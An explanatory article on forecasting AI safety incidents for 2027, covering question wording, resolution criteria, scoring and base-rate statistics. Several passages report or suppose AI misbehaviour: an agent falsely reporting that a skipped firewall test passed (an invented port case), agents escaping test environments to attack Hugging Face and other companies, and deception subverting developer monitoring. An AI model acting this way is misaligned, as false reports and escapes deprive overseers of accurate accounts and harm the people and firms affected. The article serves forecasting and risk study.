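# Forecasting AI safety incidents over one year: base rates for major cyberattacks and for deployed models caught deceiving

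## What a one-year forecast of an AI incident involves

A one-year forecast of an AI incident is an estimate of the probability that a particular kind of event will happen within a specified twelve-month period. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or near harm, though the organisations that list such events each use different criteria.

Two questions about 2027 illustrate most of the difficulties: whether AI will play a material part in a major cyberattack, and whether someone will catch a deployed model (one that customers or the public can use) deceiving its users or operators. Deception here means false or concealing output that serves some goal, so a chatbot that simply gets a date wrong does not qualify. A chatbot that claims to have run a test it skipped, in order to pass the work off as finished, might qualify. Forecasters have to define "major", "material"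 and "catch" first, because otherwise two people could agree on every fact of 2027 and still disagree about whether either event happened.

### Who needs the numbers

Insurers have the most direct use for one-year forecasts. A premium depends on how often losses occur and how large they are, and commercial policies usually run for a year, so insurers can use an annual loss frequency directly in setting the price. They mostly lack that figure for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from a Washington think tank, finds that generative AI fails outright on three of the nine criteria the industry uses to judge whether a risk is insurable, one of which is loss frequency. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* likewise attributes the difficulty of pricing to the small number of past claims.

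In the meantime, insurers have to decide whether to cover AI losses. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, two researchers at the think tank RAND, read the policy forms that insurers file with American state regulators. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some cover them by name, and the largest group has policies that do neither. An insurer can write an exclusion without estimating a probability, which may be part of the appeal. State commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests for such exclusions by April 2026, according to press reporting cited by CSIS.

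Developers face a different decision, whether to release a model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, commits developers who sign the code to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The code suggests historical incident data as one input. But signatories may express the estimate in words such as "unlikely", so they can comply without giving a number that anyone could later check.

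Regulators and government safety institutes have to choose where to investigate and which harms to watch more closely. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in such institutes, industry, civil society and universities. People in all four groups asked which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe.

A company's security team wants a forecast for its own organisation. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) starts from the fact that organisations fix only 6.6% to 27.1% of their known software vulnerabilities in a month, so they have to choose which to fix first. Its method estimates how many successful exploits an organisation should expect over a period, then ranks possible repairs by how much each would lower that number. A probability for the whole world is little help in making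 that choice. If 1,000 firms each face an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year, at least one breach is almost certain, but each firm's chance is still 1%.

### The terms

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened per year or per unit of use, and only then consider what is particular to the case. For example, eight qualifying attacks in four years give a base rate of two a year.

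Those eight attacks form the reference class, the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes the base rate. The choice of class can affect the forecast more than any arithmetic that follows. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) draws its baseline mostly from statistics that predate the wide use of AI by attackers. It justifies the cut-off by citing GPT-4o, which as late as May 2024 solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of security exercises. That class is the right one for measuring what AI adds to cyber risk, but a forecast for 2027 that used it unadjusted would leave out the AI-assisted attacks it was meant to predict.

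In the RAND study, 60% of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or the improper training of models, while 84% of the generative AI incidents in a public database concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Insurers will therefore prepare for different losses depending on whether they count lawsuits or incidents.

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event counts as having happened. A clause in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, could serve as such a rule. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) explains that under this clause, a model's deception of its own developer is a "critical safety incident" only if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased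 catastrophic risk. People could disagree about whether the last condition is met, but they would have a written standard to refer to. By contrast, a forecast from the insurance broker Aon, reported by Reuters, that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027 can't be scored as worded. It is unclear whether an attack "involves" AI if the attacker has a chatbot tidy up one phishing email, and the percentage also depends on what counts as a cyberattack in the total.

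Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes instructions for a language model that estimates cyber-crime risk, with the standard example that something with a 20% likelihood should occur two times out of ten. The instructions also include a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past. Only a long run of forecasts can show calibration, because a dozen forecasts at 5% will often produce no events whether the true chance was 5% or 1%. Calibration is also not enough on its own, since a forecaster who repeats the long-run average every year may be perfectly calibrated and never distinguish a dangerous year from a quiet one.

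The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

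Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of a major AI-assisted attack and another gives 40%, and the attack happens. The 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the 40% forecast scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. In a year without such an attack, the scores would be 0.01 and 0.16. Confident errors are penalized heavily, but this gives forecasters no reason to move their forecasts towards 50%. If the true chance is q, the expected score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q, so forecasters expect the lowest score when they state the probability they believe.

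One outcome proves little about which forecast was better. Under the same formula, the two forecasts above have equal expected scores when the true chance is 25%. If the true chance was 15%, the 10% forecast was better, but it would still have scored much worse in the year the attack happened.

### Capability, behaviour, event and report

A forecaster has to distinguish four things that discussions of AI risk often confuse. A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, measured for example by the share of Cybench tasks it solves. A behaviour seen in a test is what a model did when researchers put it in a situation, often one built to provoke that behaviour. An event happens in the world and affects people or computer systems outside the test. A report is a published account of an event, and it is usually all that an outside forecaster sees.

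Several steps separate an AI capability from a published report of an incident, and each has its own probability. An event occurs only if someone uses the capability or an AI agent acts on it unprompted. Someone then has to notice the event, recognise the part AI played and be willing to publish. A test can also turn into a real event, as happened in 2026 when developers' agents got out of their test environments and attacked real companies.

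Mengesha and colleagues give a clear example of what happens when the categories mix. They studied how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users who come to them for support. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests in which the testers themselves had drawn out the harmful replies, and three were composite narratives, which can each stand for a great many people. The entries amounted to two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

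So the harm grew sixfold if one counts entries, and at least five-thousandfold if one counts estimated cases. Neither figure is a sound growth rate to assume for the next year. A single company's statement about its own users can change the estimate by orders of magnitude because it changes what outsiders know.

In practice, most forecasting questions resolve on reports of events. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in 2027 and, if it happens, a 50% chance of becoming public before the question closes, the probability of a "yes" is 30%. The gap comes partly from secrecy and partly from reporting lag, the time between an event and its entry in a record. Even well-kept records have a lag. The American cybersecurity agency CISA maintains a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and Shaffer and Voicu point out that the date of an entry gives only the latest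 time exploitation could have begun.

### The steps of a forecast

The work goes roughly in this order, although a problem at a later step often sends the forecaster back to reword the question.

1. Word the question and write the resolution criteria, including the sources that will settle it.
2. Choose a reference class, count the past cases, and turn the count into an annual rate and then into a probability of at least one event in the year.
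3. Find out what the available incident records include, and what they miss.
4. For the cyberattack question, estimate how often major attacks of any kind occur, then the share in which AI plays a material part and how quickly that share is changing.
5. For the deception question, start from the public cases so far. Then work from the other end: how often models deceive per task, how many tasks people give them, and how likely it is that a case is noticed and published.
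6. Compare the result with how earlier forecasts of similar events turned out.
7. State a probability for the year, with reasons, and score it when the year is over.

### Why this case is hard

ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so forecasters have only about four years of cases involving widely used general-purpose models. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. AI-related cyberattacks are still easier to forecast than some other risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts them with sophisticated biological attacks, for which the modern base rate of success is effectively zero. With no outcomes to test models of biological attacks against, estimates remain structured expert judgement, whereas estimates for cyberattacks can draw on vulnerability databases, breach reports and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). Deception by deployed models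 is less well recorded than cyberattacks are. A false claim that an operator spots in time is a near miss, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI.

Use of AI is also growing quickly, which increases exposure, the amount of use over which incidents could occur. A model that deceives at the same rate per task as last year's will produce more deception if people give it ten times as many tasks. Rapid change can throw off even forecasts based on long records. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, projected a median of 59,427 newly published software vulnerabilities for 2026. Shaffer and Voicu report that the total through April was 46.3% above the forecast path, and that FIRST raised its median for the year to 65,632. FIRST named AI-assisted discovery and an expansion of the programme that assigns vulnerability numbers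 as the two main causes. The original forecast may still prove reasonable, since its 90% upper bound was near 118,000.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on who looks for them and who publishes them. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count combines people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the harm per use, so a rise in any of these will raise the count. News-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events that the English-language press covers. Legal reporting duties will be of limited help to outside forecasters. California's law, and New York's from 2027, bind only a few frontier developers and do not require public disclosure. A developer could therefore report a serious case of deception to the authorities in full without it appearing in any public database.

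Private records have the same weakness. Shaffer and Voicu describe a security control that detects 70% of attempted exploits and doesn't log the rest, so an analyst who relied on its logs would conclude that it stops nearly everything. AI providers watch their own systems partly with automated monitors, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

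## How the wording of a question changes its probability

Nobody could score the forecast "A serious AI safety incident will occur in 2027." It fails the political scientist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which requires that a clairvoyant able to see the whole of 2027 could say for certain whether the event happened. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, published by the large forecasting site Metaculus for its contributors, lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among the questions that do not easily pass. A clairvoyant could watch everything the AI did and still not know what to count as a goal. Metaculus recommends replacing such a question with several narrower ones that people can check.

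To write a narrower question about an AI incident, a forecaster has to settle at least six things:

- how much harm the event must cause, and over what period
- what part AI must play: sole cause, main cause, material help, or only a suspected role
- whether a system under test counts, or only a deployed model
- who has to confirm the event
- whether the event or its disclosure has to fall within the year
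- what happens if people still disagree at the end

### How much harm

Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has two versions with different thresholds for harm. In January 2025, 135 forecasters gave a median of 75% that a malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A month earlier, 36 forecasters gave a median of 25% for at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Over the seven years to the end of 2031, these medians correspond to constant risks of about 18% and 4% a year.

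By October 2025 both medians had risen, to 80% and 40%, according to the figures displayed beside another Metaculus question, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023). Any event big enough for the larger question also satisfies the smaller one, so the October figures imply that if AI malfunctions cause at least one disaster of the smaller size, there is a 50% chance that at least one reaches the larger size. That seems high, and it may have more to do with who answered, since 141 people had forecast the smaller question and only 41 the larger. The gap between the two forecasts also depends on which average is used. In the earlier copies, the means were 64.1% and 30.5%, much closer together than the medians.

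The thresholds also differ in how much financial damage they count as equivalent to one death. The amount is $10 million for the smaller Metaculus threshold (100 deaths or $1 billion), $200 million for the larger one (1,000 deaths or $200 billion), and $2 billion for the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (50 deaths or $100 billion). A software outage that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would meet only the smaller Metaculus threshold. A plane crash that killed 150 people would meet both that threshold and the Forecasting Research Institute's.

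Manifold, where people trade mostly with play money, has a question titled *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. Its threshold is also $1 billion or 100 lives, but its rules count each death as $10 million and add that to the other damage. An accident with 60 deaths and $600 million in damage would total $1.2 billion and count on Manifold, but it would meet neither Metaculus threshold.

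Harm can also build up slowly, and questions differ on whether they count it. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, copied from Nicholas Carlini's forecasting questions, counts only harm within a three-day period. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars add up over the years. The total depends partly on how much the cars are driven, so it can grow large even if the fleet is statistically safer than human drivers.

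### What part AI played

The Manifold question about $1 billion or 100 lives covers only incidents that result directly from an AI's decisions, actions or output and that would not have happened without the AI. The AI must also be "sufficiently advanced", which rules out traditional software bugs and narrow tools such as speech recognition.

These rules were hard to apply to a real case, even though they seem strict. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. A commenter on Manifold suggested that the incident described in the question may already have happened, if ChatGPT or a similar tool wrote the bug. Another comment, apparently from the question's author, replied that if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code, it would be hard to attribute the failure fully to AI, since lots of people use smart autocomplete and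 nobody blames it for their bugs.

The commenter offered no evidence that AI had written the faulty code. Even if it had, only CrowdStrike could know that, or how carefully anyone had read the code, although everyone could see the crashed computers. As programmers accept more code from AI, more ordinary outages will raise the same doubt about whether AI wrote the faulty code.

The author added further sensible rules when traders asked, but people had already traded without them. A disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause one and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI serves as a research assistant. An attack by terrorists who used ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb would not count, but it would if ChatGPT invented a new type of bomb that made a much bigger explosion possible.

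Carlini's wording requires AI to be the "primary cause", which the rules explain as legal or moral fault. If a bridge designed by an AI collapses, the collapse counts against the AI if no human reviewed the design, but the fault is the engineer's if an engineer who knew the system was fallible signed it off. This test is easier to apply than a general test of causation because a sign-off leaves a record. However, companies could reduce the number of disasters counted as AI-caused to zero by having a person sign off everything, even without reading it.

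Many questions about cyberattacks have a lower threshold. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) required only that attackers use a large language model "in some important way" before 2025, and it resolved No. "In some important way" is as vague as "involves" in Aon's forecast.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) dealt with that problem by listing what counts. The question covered critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. An attack counted as AI-enabled if it used AI-generated phishing or if credible reporting described it with a term such as "AI-assisted". *Best practices for question writing* says "trivial pathways" can make a question miss the uncertainty its author meant to capture, and the phishing clause looks like one. The damage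 threshold was also low, at a two-hour outage or losses of more than $1 million.

Even so, the crowd's final forecast was only 4%, and the question resolved No. Each condition is fairly easy to meet alone, but a single attack had to meet all of them, including credible attribution to a state, within about six months. The question's background notes mention an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did roughly 80–90% of the work. A repeat of that campaign would not have counted, because the rules exclude espionage that does not disrupt operations.

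### Test systems, confirmation and dates

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as the work of an autonomous AI agent system from end to end. The incident would probably count under a question about autonomous attacks, but it might not under one about deployed models, since OpenAI (2026) states that the pre-release model involved was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The wording also has to cover a publicly available model that misbehaves in a company's own test, because "deployed model" could mean that the model is on sale somewhere or that a customer was using it at the time.

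The same case shows why a question needs a rule for which date counts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* places activity in the attack between 9 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. If a question had closed on 15 July, the event would have fallen inside the window and the disclosure outside it. A gap of a few days rarely matters for a one-year forecast, but a gap of months does. If every disclosure took three months, a question that required both the event and its disclosure to fall in 2027 would cover only events from the first nine months. The simplest remedy is to count events in 2027 but resolve the question in the middle of 2028, although forecasters would wait longer for their scores.

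An event from before the window can also make a question ambiguous. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether Facebook would, before 2026, introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations. The question resolved as ambiguous because the feature already existed and the author hadn't known. This could easily happen with AI incidents, because somebody may find an earlier case in old logs.

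A requirement for confirmation lowers the probability further. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"* is about whether the agents in the Hugging Face attack took any of OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In September 2026, the forecast from 14 people was 7%. A reader can't tell from that figure whether they thought a theft was unlikely or thought proof was unlikely to emerge by the end of the year.

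The probability also depends on who has to confirm the event. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against questions that depend on a person or group using particular words. It gives the example of asking when a losing election candidate will concede, because people under pressure to make a statement often choose vague language. A developer whose model has deceived customers is in a similar position and may well prefer "unexpected behaviour" to "deception", so a question that relies on the developer's word will be biased towards No. Many security companies sell protection against AI-powered attacks, which gives them an incentive to call an attack "AI-powered". A question that relies on their label will therefore be biased towards Yes.

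Some questions require wide agreement instead of confirmation by a particular source. The 2023 question by dschwarz and will_aldred required that a disaster of more than $1 billion be "widely" attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it about 1%, and it resolved No. *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, also by dschwarz and will_aldred, used the same phrase with a much lower threshold, and the forecast in October 2024 was 5%. An attack whose victims never agreed on the cause would not count under either question, however much AI had contributed.

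The standard of proof can also be lower than general agreement. A Manifold question about AI agents damaging large companies in 2026 requires only a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that each condition is more likely true than not.

### One claim as three questions

Here are three ways to turn "a serious AI safety incident will occur in 2027" into a question that someone could resolve.

1. The damage question: will a single event in 2027 cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in direct losses, with an AI malfunction as its main cause? A court or government investigation must name the malfunction as the main cause by 30 June 2028. Otherwise the answer is No.
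2. The attack question: will a cyberattack in 2027 shut down a hospital, port, power or telecoms service for at least 24 hours, with AI doing a substantial part of the attackers' work? A national cybersecurity agency must confirm both points by 30 June 2028. Otherwise the answer is No.
3. The deception question: will a model that customers or the public can use give a user or operator a false account of its own actions, in order to serve a goal, during ordinary use in 2027? The logs must be public by 30 June 2028, and a panel of three researchers, named in advance, decides whether the falsehood served a goal. If most of the panel can't tell, nobody receives a score.

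In an invented case, a port operator tells a commercially available AI agent in October 2027 to update its firewall and test the result. The agent skips the test but reports that the firewall passed, and an engineer approves the change. Two weeks later, criminals who used AI to map the network and write the attack code get in through a gap that the test would have found. The port closes for four days, costing the operator and its customers $1.2 billion. In April 2028 the national cybersecurity agency publishes its investigation and the agent's logs. The agency names the criminals as the main cause and confirms that AI did much of their work. The agent's developer says that the agent mistook an old test result for a new one.

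The damage question resolves No because the AI malfunction was not the main cause of the losses, although they were large enough. The attack question resolves Yes. The deception question is not scored, because two of the three panel members decide they can't tell from the logs whether the agent knowingly presented unfinished work as finished or made an honest mistake.

Small edits would change all three results. If the damage question required only a material contribution from AI, the answer would probably be Yes. If the attack had to be confirmed by 31 December 2027, the answer would be No. If any false report counted as deception, the deception question would almost certainly resolve Yes, because even ordinary errors, which are common, would count.

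### Who decides, and what it costs

Metaculus has two labels for questions it can't answer Yes or No. "Ambiguous" means the facts are unclear, as with the port's AI agent. "Annulled" means the facts are clear but the question fails to cover them, or rests on an assumption that turned out false. Metaculus scores neither kind. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own.

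The Manifold question about $1 billion or 100 lives has a similar rule. If a year contains a borderline event and no clear one, the question resolves N/A, and traders lose any profit they had made on it. Suppose a year has a 20% chance of a clear case, a 20% chance of borderline cases only, and a 60% chance of neither. Trades don't count if there are only borderline cases, so the right price is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. That is above the 20% chance of a clear case and below the 40% chance of a clear or borderline one.

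One trader thought it unfair to cancel the profits and proposed resolving borderline years to a percentage. The author was willing to consider 50% but thought finer grades would be too subjective. If every borderline year resolved to 50%, the right price in the example would be 30%.

The most precise way to settle borderline cases is to name a fixed source, such as a database or a government list, and accept whatever it contains. Anyone can then check the answer in a few minutes, but people end up forecasting what the source will record, including its gaps and quirks. For example, OECD's *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025) classifies news articles that merely predict AI-driven attacks as AI hazards. If a question resolved on the number of hazards in the OECD's monitor, more such articles would look like a rise in danger.

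Sources can also disappear. By default, Metaculus treats a source as a stand-in for the true answer and looks for an equivalent if it fails, unless the question's author says otherwise. This allows more questions to be resolved but reintroduces some discretion.

A strict reading of the rules can also lead to a bad resolution when the source is reliable. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a case where many traders on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, lost money because of the wording. The commenter adds that Metaculus questions quite often resolve against the obvious answer on what most people would call a technicality.

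A named judge can avoid that by asking what the question meant, and can handle cases that nobody foresaw. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision. The rules of Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* require the AI to have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement, and people will disagree about who counts as smart. One commenter on Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* objected to the words "directly and unambiguously" because any result would reveal more about the resolver than about the question.

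Judges may also have a stake in the result. The person who wrote the $1 billion question promised not to bet on it, while Metaculus does not let people resolve public questions they wrote. It's best to appoint the judge at the start. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants that regularly sell cultured animal products. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to refine the terms as well as settle the dispute.

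A panel reduces the influence of any one person's views, but it takes more time. Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils, which may be a group or a single person, for questions that could be in the top 1% for impact. It normally rejects ordinary questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The port case would take far longer than that, so a site with such a limit will tend to publish questions about incidents with an obvious cause.

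Panels also help less when their members think alike. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents resolve 1,499 questions on current affairs, with a different model to break ties. The three agents disagreed on 131 questions. Two of them had identical instructions and disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, at least 100 times. Without the tie-breaker, the agents would have annulled no questions as faulty. An expert who checked 100 at random, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, thought that three needed annulling. The historical annulment rate on Metaculus is about 8%.

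In that sample of 100, Bosse and colleagues found one question that the system had resolved Yes but should have resolved No. One case is too few to establish an error rate. A rate of 1% would matter little for their questions, about 29% of which resolved Yes, but it would matter much more for rare events. If an event has a 2% chance of happening and the resolver wrongly answers Yes in 1% of the cases where it doesn't happen, about a third of its Yes answers will be false.

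## Turning past counts into a one-year probability

Once a question has clear resolution criteria, a forecaster can count the past events that would have met them. The resulting base rate, written λ when it is a number of events per year, is not yet a probability, because it can exceed 1, as it does when two events a year give λ = 2.

To convert a rate into a probability, cut the year into n short slices, each with a chance λ/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice stays quiet is (1 − λ/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λ), where exp means a power of the constant e, about 2.718. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

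P(at least one event in the year) = 1 − exp(−λ)

An average of two events a year gives an 86% chance of at least one in a given year, one a year gives 63%, and one every ten years gives 9.5%. The rate and the probability are nearly equal when the rate is low, so confusing them does little harm, but the gap starts to matter above about 0.3 events a year.

Statisticians call this the Poisson model. It assumes that events are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of another, and that the rate stays constant across the years counted and the year ahead.

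Records of cyber incidents violate both assumptions. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds signs that malicious data breaches spill over from company to company, but no such effect for most other kinds of cyber event in its data. *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021) concludes that the times between recorded hacking breaches in the United States do not fit a Poisson model. The rate also changes over time. In breach notices that US state attorneys general publish, *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) finds a fairly stable frequency before 2020 and a rise afterwards. Forecasters still usually start with the Poisson formula because they can correct it for each of these problems separately.

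### Few past events, or none

If nothing has happened in three years, the count divided by the years is zero, and the formula gives a 0% chance for next year. That is far too confident, because an event that happens once every five years on average still has a 55% chance of not happening in a three-year period.

The same problem appears in *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), which uses a four-year record to estimate how often power stations and other sources suddenly disconnect from an electricity grid. Any source without a recorded failure got a rate of zero, so it added nothing to the calculated risk, however large it was.

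The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible rate is before anyone looks at the count. For Poisson events the most convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which works as if the forecaster had already seen a events in b years. After k real events in T real years, the estimated rate is (a + k)/(b + T). Averaging exp(−λ) over all the rates that remain plausible gives the chance of a quiet year, and so:

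P(at least one event next year) = 1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + 1))^(a + k)

Priors meant to contain as little information as possible set b to zero and differ only in a. The Jeffreys prior, after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, sets a to one half:

P(at least one event next year) = 1 − (T/(T + 1))^(k + ½)

With no events in three years, the probability of at least one in the next year is 1 − (3/4)^½, or about 13%. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, uses an exponent of 1 instead and gives 1 − 3/4, or 25%. Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial that succeeds if an event occurs. After S successes in n trials, the chance of success in the next trial is (S + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/5, or 20%.

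The same empty record has now produced estimates of 13%, 20% and 25%. Laplace's figure of 20% depends on treating each year as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the answer changes with the unit of time. If the trials are months, the record holds 36 months without an event, and the chance of at least one event in the next 12 months is 12/49, or 24.5%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 25%, the same as under the flat prior. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend a formula that matches the flat prior. They also warn that it is aggressive, because it adds one imaginary event to the record, and that it works badly for events that a forecaster has good reason to think rare.

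One argument for the Jeffreys prior is consistency. A prior that is flat over the rate of events is not flat over the average gap between them, although the two describe the same thing. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) recommends the Jeffreys prior because it gives compatible answers for both. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* favours the flat prior as a practical choice for physicists, on the grounds that a prior should suit what the detector could observe. Scientists seldom build a detector for something they expect never to see. But people who write questions about AI disasters may ask because the event would be terrible, not because they think it likely, which is a reason to default to the lower figure that the Jeffreys prior gives.

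The choice matters much less once the record includes several events. The table shows the chance of at least one event next year, based on a three-year record.

| Events in three years | Poisson with λ = k/T | Jeffreys prior | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13% | 25% |
| 1 | 28% | 35% | 44% |
| 3 | 63% | 63% | 68% |
| 9 | 95% | 93% | 94% |

Adding a whole imaginary event instead of half of one barely changes the estimated rate when there are nine real events, but doubles it when there are none. According to *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024), the prior can strongly influence the estimate when the true probability is around 1/n or smaller, where n is the number of observations. With three yearly observations, that includes any event with an annual probability of about one in three or less.

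A forecaster who knows something about the event can do better than any of these defaults. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, objects that both Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior for yes-or-no trials start from a 50% chance of success in the first trial. His subject is when AI will match people at virtually any cognitive task. Applied to the years since 1956, when the field began, Laplace's rule would have implied a 91% chance of success within the first ten years of research. Davidson replaces the 50% with a probability taken from reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. If the chance in the first trial is 1/N, and the prior contains v imaginary successes, then after n failures the chance in the next trial is:

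1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1, and three failures give 1/5, as before. The Jeffreys version has N = 2 and v = ½, which gives 12.5%, slightly below the Poisson answer because it allows only one event per year. If comparable events suggest a 5% chance in the first year, then N = 20, and with v = 1 the forecast after three quiet years is 1/23, or 4.3%. This small change is reasonable because a 5% annual risk usually produces three quiet years in a row.

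An informative prior can produce misleading intervals even when its average is correct. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* tests a prior with an average of 1 in 1,000 on an event whose true probability is exactly 1 in 1,000. The resulting intervals contain the true value only around 10% of the time, because most of the prior's weight is much closer to zero than its average is. The paper proposes choosing the prior by where its density peaks instead of by its average.

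These priors all give zero weight to the possibility that the event can't happen. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* discusses the biologist Haldane's rule, which allows for this possibility. If a forecaster starts out 50% sure that an event is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace, three years without the event raise the 50% to 80%. The chance of the event next year is then the remaining 20% times Laplace's 20%, or 4%. Allowing for impossibility makes sense if the event may need a physical or technical step nobody has shown to be possible, but makes little sense if the event has already happened in a test or on a smaller scale.

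The start of the record can also bias the count. People often begin a list because something striking has just happened, so the list is certain to contain at least one event. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving that first event out. Suppose the first event happened exactly three years ago and two more have followed. Under the Jeffreys prior, counting all three gives a 63% chance of another event in the next year, and counting only the later two gives 51%.

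### Clustered events

Suppose two kinds of event each happened four times in four years. The first kind had yearly counts of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the second had 0, 0, 4 and 0. Both average one a year, so the Poisson formula gives each a 63% chance of happening at least once in a year, although the second kind happened in only one of the four years.

The negative binomial distribution allows for this. It has a mean, μ, and a dispersion parameter, r, and its variance is μ + μ²/r, whereas a Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. The chance of at least one event is:

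P(at least one event in the year) = 1 − (r/(r + μ))^r

The name "dispersion" is confusing, because a small r means strong clustering. With a mean of one event a year, the chance of at least one is about 42% at r = 0.5, 50% at r = 1 and 61% at r = 10, and it approaches the Poisson figure of 63% as r grows. Epidemiologists use the same parameter for diseases. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* explains that a sufficiently small value means a few super-spreaders cause most of the infections. Similarly, one flaw in widely used software may lead to a burst of attacks within a month, followed by none for years.

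A quick check for clustering is to divide the variance of the counts by their mean. A Poisson process gives a ratio of about 1. *Malware in the Future* (2017) reports a ratio of 15.29 for weekly counts of cyber events that security analysts detected over 366 weeks, but *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports only 1.2 for monthly counts of incidents involving self-driving cars.

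Four yearly counts are too few to estimate r with any confidence. The counts 0, 0, 4 and 0 have a variance of 4, which gives r = 1/3 and a 37% chance of at least one event, but a single event in the next year would change the estimate of r a good deal. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, used simulated data to show that small samples and under-counting can also bias the estimate upwards. An overestimate of r understates the clustering and makes the annual probability too high. It is safer to try several values of r and see how much the probability changes.

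Often the better solution is to count each campaign as one event. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, point out that a breach at a shared supplier can count either as one event or as a set of linked events at the supplier's clients. If the question is whether at least one event will occur, it doesn't matter how many companies a campaign hits. If the four events in the third year all came from one campaign, the record contains one event in four years, and the Jeffreys formula gives 28%.

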